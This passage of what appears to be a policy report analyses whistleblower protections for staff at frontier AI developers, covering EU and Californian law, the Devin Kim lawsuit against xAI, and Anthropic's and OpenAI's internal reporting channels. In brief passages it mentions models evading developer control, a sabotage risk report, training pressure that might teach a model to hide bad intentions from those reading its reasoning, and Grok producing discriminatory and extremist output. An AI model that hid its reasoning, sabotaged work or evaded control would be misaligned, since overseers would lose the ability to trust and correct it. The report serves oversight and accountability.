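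The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a separate commitment on whistleblowing. Signatories with more than 50 employees would set up reporting channels and protect whistleblowers as the EU Whistleblower Directive requires. The draft summarised the main duties, including acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. It also proposed ways to measure performance. Companies could offer an anonymous channel specifically for concerns about models with systemic risk, record how many reports of each kind they received, and track how quickly they responded.

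By contrast, companies were only "encouraged" to promote risk culture. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, objected to the draft's reliance on voluntary language and counted 30 uses of "are encouraged".

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made risk culture a duty. It also replaced the whistleblowing commitment with a narrower one. Signatories would not retaliate against workers who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or national authorities, and would tell workers once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports. The draft removed the performance measures from the whole Code. Some companies had read the measures on dividing responsibilities as compulsory, which the drafters had not intended.

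The drafters explained the narrower commitment in notes to the text. Some of those consulted had worried that a summary of the Directive might differ from the Directive and create legal confusion, so the drafters proposed moving the summary to a recital. Others had pointed out that the Directive did not apply to companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the drafters derived what they called a "modest" duty of non-retaliation from Article 55. This duty would bind every signatory, whatever its size. Article 55 is about systemic risk, which helps explain why the commitment does not cover other kinds of wrongdoing.

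Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticized the draft, saying its whistleblower protections had been "seemingly stripped back". According to its *Policy* page, AIWI led efforts to strengthen the non-retaliation commitments in the second and third drafts.

The final text protects more people and forbids retaliation in more detail, but it turns the commitment into an example:

| Version | Who is protected | Reports to whom | Status |
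|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | People covered by the Whistleblower Directive | The company or outside authorities | Commitment for companies with more than 50 employees |
| Third draft | Workers | The AI Office or national authorities | Commitment for all signatories |
| Final text | Anyone with information from work for the company | Competent authorities and probably the public | Example of an indicator |

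Two smaller changes also affected reporting. The third draft had suggested rewarding staff for "internal flagging of systemic risks". The final text mentions incentives against excessive risk-taking but not rewards for speaking up. It also replaces the yearly reminder about the AI Office's mailbox with a reminder about the company's own policy.

Unlike the drafts, the final chapter has no notes explaining the changes. Simplification is one likely reason for the demotion. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* describes the chapter as significantly streamlined, and the number of commitments fell from 16 to 10. The drafters may also have thought that a separate commitment would duplicate the law. The final text leaves the Whistleblower Directive's duties unchanged, and the Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches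 AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains.

That second reason is weaker for staff outside Europe. AIWI says the Directive mainly benefits people in Europe, and estimates that about 15,000 people work on frontier AI in the United States. The non-retaliation item applies to "any person" and has no geographical limit, so a firm commitment could have promised non-retaliation to American staff, whom the Directive generally does not protect.

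Companies and campaigners disagreed about the Code as a whole in much the same way. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups still found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to companies. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that companies had won important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

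### What companies must show

Each signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. In the framework, the company must explain who is responsible for what and give a high-level description of how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The chapter does not specifically require the company to describe its risk culture or to include survey results or the number of reports made by staff. A company could therefore name a chief risk officer and a board committee in its framework without saying whether anyone feels able to disagree with them.

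The public may see less of the framework, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

Whistleblower policies are somewhat easier to compare. AIWI reviewed six developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI). All of them acknowledged having a policy, but only OpenAI had published the full text, which it did after revelations about its restrictive non-disparagement agreements. None published data on outcomes, such as how many reports they had received or how many people had left after making one. AIWI's comparison is undated, and companies may have published more since. An unpublished policy is compatible with Measure 8.3 if workers can easily find it.

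The AI Office can request information that is not public. Signatories must keep track of the processes and main decisions in their management of systemic risk, and provide this information on request. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could, for example, agree on a common staff survey, so that the AI Office could compare developers and track trust from year to year. The survey would also need to cover whether staff expect punishment for their own mistakes, because the one described in Measure 8.3 covers only whether they are comfortable raising concerns.

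## Whistleblower laws covering AI developers' staff, and the xAI lawsuit

Measure 8.3 gives an AI developer's staff no right to sue if the company retaliates against them. That right comes from whistleblower laws, which the EU and California extended in 2026 to cover reports about AI safety. Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, is suing the company under older California law because the new law was not yet in effect then.

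| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public under conditions | 2 August 2026 for the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | 1 January 2026 |
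| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of any law | Government, managers, colleagues who can correct the problem | Well before 2025 |
| Proposed federal act | AI workers | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations | Congress, Justice Department, employer | Not law as of July 2026 |

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

Directive 2019/1937 requires each member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, so a worker in France or Ireland would sue under national law. Besides the people in the table, the directive protects former staff, job applicants, and the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives, whom the employer might punish instead.

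Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. If they suffer harm at work, such as a demotion, the court presumes that it was retaliation unless the employer proves it had a justified reason. This presumption would help in cases like those the expert panel heard about at Boeing, where staff suspected retaliation but could hardly prove it. National law must provide compensation, as well as temporary relief while the case continues. Whistleblowers who break a confidentiality agreement are not liable if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach they reported.

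The Directive protects people who go to the press in only two situations:

- They have already reported to the authorities, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The usual limit is three months, or six in justified cases.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that going to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

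A researcher who believes a company has hidden dangerous test results should therefore normally go to the AI Office and wait, unless the danger is pressing. These conditions are demanding, but much clearer than the word "publishing" in Measure 8.3.

The report must also concern a breach of law, so a breach of the voluntary Code of Practice would not be enough by itself.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

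The AI Office opened a reporting channel at the end of November 2025. According to eucrim, its permitted users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, each report comes with a secure inbox where the reporter can follow its progress and answer the AI Office's questions anonymously. NASA's analysts cannot ask questions without learning the reporter's name.

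For the first eight months of the AI Act whistleblower tool, anonymity was the only protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that until 2 August 2026 the law would not protect people whose employers retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement by reporting. Anonymity may not be enough in a small safety team, where managers could guess who had seen a particular test result.

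The AI Office has powers over companies, not individual staff, so AI engineers have less reason to fear it than American pilots had to fear the FAA. The main risk to engineers comes from their employers.

### SB 53 in California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also protects them when they disclose a breach of SB 53, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework.

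The definition of catastrophic risk, also on FindLaw, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

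The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that people inside a company can rarely calculate whether a danger meets the law's threshold, and that the law seems to treat a danger to 49 people as too small to report. An engineer who is unsure may well say nothing. The law also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large.

SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean a few members of the safety team or, since such incidents include some thefts of a model's weights, everyone who works on information security. The courts may have to decide. Contractors are generally not covered, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code still protects other employees who report violations of law, including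 breaches of SB 53, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law therefore clearly protects a warning to a manager, which the non-retaliation item in Measure 8.3 does not mention. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

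Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report anonymously through an internal process. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any whom a report accuses. At Boeing, people who reported through Speak Up often never heard the outcome, so monthly updates could considerably increase trust.

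An employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's internal reporting process, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger or breach. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company works out who they are and punishes them.

An employee who faces retaliation can sue for damages and a court order stopping it, and may recover legal fees if they win. The employee must first show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Private lawsuits are a more serious deterrent than the state's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of this size.

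The Institute found that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in late January 2026, and that only OpenAI was a large one. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so xAI probably became a large developer too after SpaceX bought it in February.

Much depends on the attorney general, who has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch were encouraged by the office's plan to hire an AI expert. They cite research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously.

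### New York, Illinois and the proposed federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not appear to have a whistleblower section. Staff in New York can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is more generous than SB 53 in some ways. Section 740 covers former employees and many independent contractors, and protects reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Institute points out that harm to a single person can be enough. Employees normally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body. If the employer retaliates, a court can order it to reinstate them and pay lost wages.

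Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is unclear whether it adds any protection for staff, but the state's general Whistleblower Act already covers employees who tell the government or their managers about suspected violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to public safety. Courts can order reinstatement and back pay under that act too.

No federal law is written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. Grassley's main argument, given in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower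 Protection Act*, is that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from speaking up.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. In July, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judged in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill met most of what strong protection requires, but warned that it could leave out outside evaluators hired to test models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

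### Devin Kim's allegations against xAI

Kim sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. The account that follows is Kim's side, which no court has tested. It comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) by Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and was promoted that December to lead its research tools. He then began to complain that the company was neglecting safety. In January 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, might give people usable instructions for bombs or biological weapons. Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless".

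In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Kim moved full-time to the safety team that month and continued studying how the model treated different racial groups. In August he sent the legal department a report concluding that Grok discriminated, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September Kim briefed Musk on the project. Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, were planning a demonstration for the following week.

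On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out", and fired him. Kim telephoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim alleges that Ba repeatedly changed the reason for it, and that one motive was to stop Kim's shares from vesting. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply.

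Kim makes five claims under California law:

1. Retaliation for reporting violations of law, under section 1102.5(b) of the Labor Code.
2. Retaliation under section 98.6, which also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects.
3. Wrongful termination in violation of public policy.
4. Unfair competition, because xAI allegedly broke the law in firing him.
5. Breach of the good faith that California law reads into every contract, mainly over the shares.

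Kim wants a jury trial and asks for lost pay, damages for emotional distress, and punitive damages.

The timing supports Kim's case because the alleged firing came three days after the briefing with Musk. But xAI could argue that Ba thought the project was failing. The changing reasons would weaken that defence, although Kim heard about some of them only from Hendrycks. Hendrycks could be a strong witness, but xAI's lawyers would probably point out that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which made Kim its president shortly before the suit. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that appointment, and also that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public answer from them and no ruling.

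Another case against SpaceX suggests how long Kim might wait. Eight engineers accuse the company of firing them in 2022 for raising concerns about sexual harassment and discrimination. *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request* (Brittain, 2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing over whether the case belonged in court or in private arbitration when an appeals court ruled for the engineers on 10 November 2026. The ruling may not help Kim if his contract has an arbitration clause, because a federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration would not cover his claims.

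### Why the date of the firing matters

Kim says he lost his job on 15 September 2025. The governor signed SB 53 two weeks later, on 29 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), with an effective date of 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). California courts presume that a new law does not apply to earlier events unless the legislature says so. Kim's lawyers did not make a claim under SB 53.

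They rely instead on section 1102.5, under which Kim must have had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law. A warning that Grok was dangerous is not enough, so the complaint connects each concern to a legal rule. For weapons, it cites a federal ban on teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction when the teacher knows they plan a violent crime. xAI might reply that nobody at the company knew of any such user. Kim doesn't have to prove that xAI broke the law, only that it was reasonable to think so.

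For racial bias, the lawyers cite a passage of California's Government Code under which AI systems "should" not discriminate. The passage reads more like a principle than a prohibition, so xAI may argue that nobody could violate it. The lawyers also cite consumer protection law, alleging that xAI misled customers about Grok's safety and fairness.

SB 53 would have made the weapons part of the case easier, because a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger without identifying a broken law. It would have done little for the complaints about bias, since discrimination is not a catastrophic risk. It might not have covered Kim's early warnings, because his main job until July 2025 was running research tools, and a court could decide that this did not make him responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents.

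Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that EU law required. The EU Directive did not cover breaches of the AI Act until a year later, and Kim worked in California in any case.

### What happens to someone who reports their own mistake

Kim was reporting what he saw as other people's failures, so his suit does not test protection for people who report their own errors. By contrast, the engineer who accidentally made a model look less capable in a cyberattack test reported their own error a month later.

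The EU Directive would protect the engineer only for reporting a breach. If a colleague had caught the error before the model's release, there might have been no breach to report, and so no protection. If the error did lead to a breach, a court would presume that any later disciplinary warning was retaliation, but the company could answer that it warns everyone who tests carelessly. The Directive also leaves people liable for acts that were not necessary to reveal the breach, which would include the engineer's careless testing.

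SB 53 might, perhaps unintentionally, protect an engineer who reports their own mistake. The company must prove that it would have punished the engineer even without the disclosure. If it learned of the mistake only from the engineer's report, it would not have punished anybody without that report, so the engineer's lawyer could argue that the law protects the engineer from punishment for the mistake itself. The company would reply that it was punishing the mistake and had merely learned of it through the disclosure. An engineer deciding whether to report cannot know which argument a court would accept. Only a covered employee whose report concerns a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 could use this argument for protection.

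The general laws in California, New York and Illinois also protect the act of reporting but not the mistake being reported, so they give less protection than Regulation 376/2014 gives an airline mechanic who reports a slip.

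## Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), by email or through an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate. A separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, sets out the rules. Anthropic first published it in December 2025, revised it internally in February 2026 and posted the revision on 24 March. The RSP is voluntary, so breaching it may not be illegal, and staff who report a breach may have only the company's promise to protect them.

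### How a report moves through the company

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its models are and what the company is doing about it. Suppose a Risk Report states that Anthropic monitors all internal use of a new model, and a researcher discovers that the monitoring has been off for a month. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must either keep its practices in line with such descriptions or track and report noteworthy changes. If nobody recorded the lapse, the researcher may have found a breach.

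A researcher who isn't sure whether something breaches the policy can ask informally first. Anthropic doesn't count this as a report, which lets staff raise a question without accusing a colleague. But the company's duties to investigate, keep a record and tell the board begin only when it receives a report. At Boeing, concerns that employees took to their managers did not always reach the safety management system. A concern at Anthropic could similarly go unrecorded if the researcher gets a reassuring answer and never files a report.

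The researcher makes a formal report by writing to the company or using the hotline, either anonymously or by name. The compliance team handles the report, and it is investigated by either another senior leader or the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the RSP. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though the RSP does not require that person to come from outside management.

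If the investigation confirms the breach, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether confirmed or not, which makes it harder for an executive to hide a report by dismissing it. Anthropic must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also tell the public, so the public might never hear of a serious breach. The RSP contains no promise to tell the reporter the outcome.

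The channel's biggest weakness is that the RSO approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the RSP, and also receives reports that someone has broken it. In the example, the RSO may have approved the model partly because of the monitoring, and might then have to decide whether the lapse was a breach. The researcher can report to another executive instead, but that person also works for Anthropic. By contrast, when an American pilot files an ASAP report, the pilots' union and the FAA each have a seat on the committee that judges it.

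### What the promise covers

The policy protects staff who report in good faith. In workplace policies, "good faith" usually means that they honestly believe what they report, even if an investigation proves them wrong.

The policy also has a section on "protected activity", which is conduct the company may not punish staff for. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic considers that the law protects staff who raise concerns internally about RSP noncompliance. AIWI asked which law. The question is fair because most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct or serious danger, and a missed deadline in a voluntary policy may be neither. SB 53 protects some staff who report that a large developer has broken its published framework, but Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in separate documents. A court might not treat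 every breach of the RSP as a breach of SB 53.

Staff who suffer retaliation complain to their manager or to a People Partner, a member of the personnel department. But the manager may be the one retaliating, and the People Partner also works for Anthropic. Anthropic promises in the RSP to protect reporters, so retaliating against one would breach the policy, and the victim could in principle file a second noncompliance report instead.

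The channel covers only noncompliance with the RSP. Staff must report fraud, harassment and other wrongdoing elsewhere, under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote its assessment.

The RSP also does not protect staff from discipline for their mistakes. If the researcher had switched off the monitoring by mistake, Anthropic could not punish them for reporting it, but "corrective action" might include a warning for the mistake itself. The word "proportional" offers some reassurance, but a European airline mechanic has a much firmer guarantee under Regulation 376/2014.

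### The December 2025 version and AIWI's assessment

Anthropic had a reporting policy long before it published one. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an early account of how the RSP was working, the company said employees could report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Readers asked to see the policy, and one suggested an outside auditor could at least review it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Anthropic said its policy was not public but it expected to share more soon.

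The version it published that December sent reports to the RSO (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the RSO. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employers. The February revision added more channels and the informal inquiries. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes to the RSP that the revision also aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, released the same month. It gives no reason for the extra channels, but they fix an obvious problem. Previously, staff who doubted the RSO's impartiality could report to someone else only if their report concerned the RSO.

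AIWI welcomed the December policy. Anthropic was the second large developer to publish one, after OpenAI, and AIWI credited it with being the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That may be a little generous, because AIWI had been campaigning publicly for such policies since July, and SB 53, which includes rules on internal reporting, took effect two weeks after AIWI's article appeared.

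AIWI also thought Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system. But it called the policy "partial" because of its narrow scope, and could not tell how far the policy covered contractors and research partners. AIWI judged only openness and left the quality of the protections for a later evaluation.

As a next step, AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often the people who report suffer retaliation, and how satisfied those people are with the process. The share of anonymous reports is a useful measure because staff who trust the company have less reason to hide their names.

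In its article, AIWI also warns staff that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the victim had reported internally first. Most whistleblowers start with their employer, so they would make up most of the victims even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than going to the government.

### What staff can report when the RSP changes

Anthropic released five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026, and each one could change what counts as noncompliance. The CEO and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

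Version 3.0 made the largest change to the policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

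Some situations that staff could have reported under an earlier version would be harder to report, or impossible, under a later one:

| Situation | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finish three days after a three-month deadline | Breach under version 1.0 | No breach under version 2.0, which allowed six months |
| A model reaches a danger threshold before the matching safeguards are ready | Version 2.2: the company must promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Version 3.0: the company must disclose the risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
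| AI progress is steady, but only because AI is doing much of the research | Version 3.3: unclear whether this crosses the threshold for automated research | Version 3.4: it does not |
| Most staff cannot see the full text of a Risk Report | Version 3.3: breach if they have regular clearance | Version 3.4: no breach if at least 200 employees can see it |

The second row is the most important. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required interim measures if the company could not put the necessary safeguards in place immediately, so a safety engineer could have reported that the measures were inadequate. Under version 3.0, the same engineer would usually have to show that Anthropic had failed to describe or justify the risk properly. There are exceptions; for example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it must delay development as needed until it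 has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The new public goals for safety work are also hard to enforce through the channel. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments", so missing one is not a breach if the company reports the failure. The company does promise to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it cannot meet it. An employee could report that Anthropic had weakened a goal for that reason, but would need evidence of management's motive and could still lose a dispute over what "strive" requires.

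Defenders of version 3.0 rightly point out that changing a policy is different from violating it, but that distinction also limits what employees can report through the channel. An employee who thinks a new version is dangerous has no breach to report if the board approved it and Anthropic published it on time.

However, version 3.0 gave staff more procedures to check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Staff can easily tell whether the company missed a deadline or skipped an approval. It is less clear whether they could report that a Risk Report is misleading, because Anthropic states in the RSP only that it intends its reports to be candid. Some of the RSP's defenders would count knowingly misleading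 content as a serious violation.

Employees who think a model is too dangerous can say so without alleging a breach, because Anthropic asks for internal feedback on each draft Risk Report. It sends the feedback to the CEO and the RSO, who make the final decision, and then to the board and the Trust. An employee's concerns can therefore reach the board, but only after the CEO and the RSO have approved the report.

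Staff can also help catch excessive secrecy. If the public version of a Risk Report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of the report. The RSP relies on employees who have read the full text to object to such omissions. Version 3.4 reduced the number of people who must be able to read that text because, Anthropic said, some of the information had become too sensitive to share with the whole of a growing company. This reason is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

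### The shortfalls of October 2024

Anthropic has admitted to breaking the letter of its own policy. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed four shortfalls:

1. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and extended the interval to six months.
2. It replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without amending the policy. The old wording was ambiguous about whether it had to, and the new version resolved this.
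3. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. An internal report had recorded the gap, and Anthropic began tracking such gaps systematically.
4. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. It said current methods could not measure such margins with confidence, and noted this in the new version.

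Anthropic judged that none of the four posed more than minimal risk. A three-day delay matters very little, but leaving out the techniques could matter a good deal because it can make a model look weaker than it is, as the engineer's wrong setting did in the cyberattack test described earlier.

Anthropic dealt with most of the shortfalls by changing the policy. This can be the right response, for example when a deadline forces staff to rush a safety test. Marx would change a system that tempts people to take shortcuts. But a company that can rewrite any rule it has broken may gradually accept lower standards. The current RSP partly guards against this by requiring Anthropic to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, though the reviewers don't assess whether the results were safe.

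Anthropic credits its own review with finding the shortfalls and does not mention any staff reports. Publishing the shortfalls was still useful because employees could see the company admit mistakes without naming or blaming anyone.

### How much staff use the channel

The best public evidence about the channel comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise help cause a catastrophe. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

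The figure covers only one kind of risk, comes from the company, and doesn't show whether the channel works. There may have been nothing to report, or staff may not have known about the channel or trusted it. As in Edmondson's hospital study, a low count can mean that people aren't reporting problems. Anthropic's log of RSP changes, last updated on 26 May 2026, gives no totals for other kinds of report.

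Staff may also raise problems in other ways. One Anthropic employee has written online that, in practice, they would post a compliance concern in whichever Slack channel seemed most suitable, and that this happens occasionally. If so, that is encouraging, because people who expect punishment don't usually describe problems in front of colleagues. But this is one employee's account, and a newcomer or someone with a complaint about a senior colleague may be much less willing to post. The board may never see these messages, because its quarterly updates cover only reports of potential noncompliance.

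METR's review describes an error that came to light because an outsider asked a precise question, which is a check that a reporting channel does not provide. Anthropic had told METR that it put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Researchers read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and such pressure might teach a model to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It is not known whether any employee had already noticed the error.

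METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers. Otherwise, the company's argument that it has found no worrying incidents is not very persuasive.

### Jacob Coxon's testimony

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), published in October, includes a video whose title mentions testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower". This is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. CBS had interviewed Coxon in September for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), and Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) listed Coxon among the whistleblowers due to speak.

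Coxon had announced his resignation on X on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their willingness to do so under their own names is a good sign, though knowing how the company treated them afterwards would be more informative.

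Coxon, who testified voluntarily, said at the hearing that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. The Associated Press article *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes him as saying the companies run on a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later. Staff from Anthropic and three other companies told the council they were focused on safety.

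News coverage of the resignation and the hearing does not mention whether Coxon had used Anthropic's noncompliance channel, so his case is not evidence that the channel failed. It would have been a poor fit for his main complaint, which was about the race itself, because the RSP does not commit Anthropic to leaving the race. He was freer to speak publicly because the RSP bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

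One of his claims might have suited the channel better. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. If an Anthropic Risk Report had listed careful human code review as a safeguard, and staff had quietly stopped doing it, an employee could have reported that as a breach of the RSP. However, the engineers who had stopped checking would be best placed to know about the breach, and they would have to report themselves.

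## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and the October 2026 firings

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, and the current version covers far more kinds of concern than Anthropic's noncompliance channel. It protects staff who raise concerns inside the company or with the authorities, but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say that talking to outside safety groups was part of their work. Many of the facts needed to settle the dispute are not public.

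### The disputes of 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from the promise.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI companies to give up such agreements, welcome open criticism, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that companies needed to protect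 trade secrets.

In April 2024, OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. That month it also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy, three pages long, in October 2024.

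### Two kinds of report

The current policy, which OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January, runs to 13 pages. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and it treats reports of misconduct very differently from concerns about AI safety:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, leaks, intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Dangerous model behaviour, weak safeguards, noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework |
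| Process | Investigation | Review, expressly not a formal investigation |
| What the company tries to establish | Whether someone broke the law or company policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
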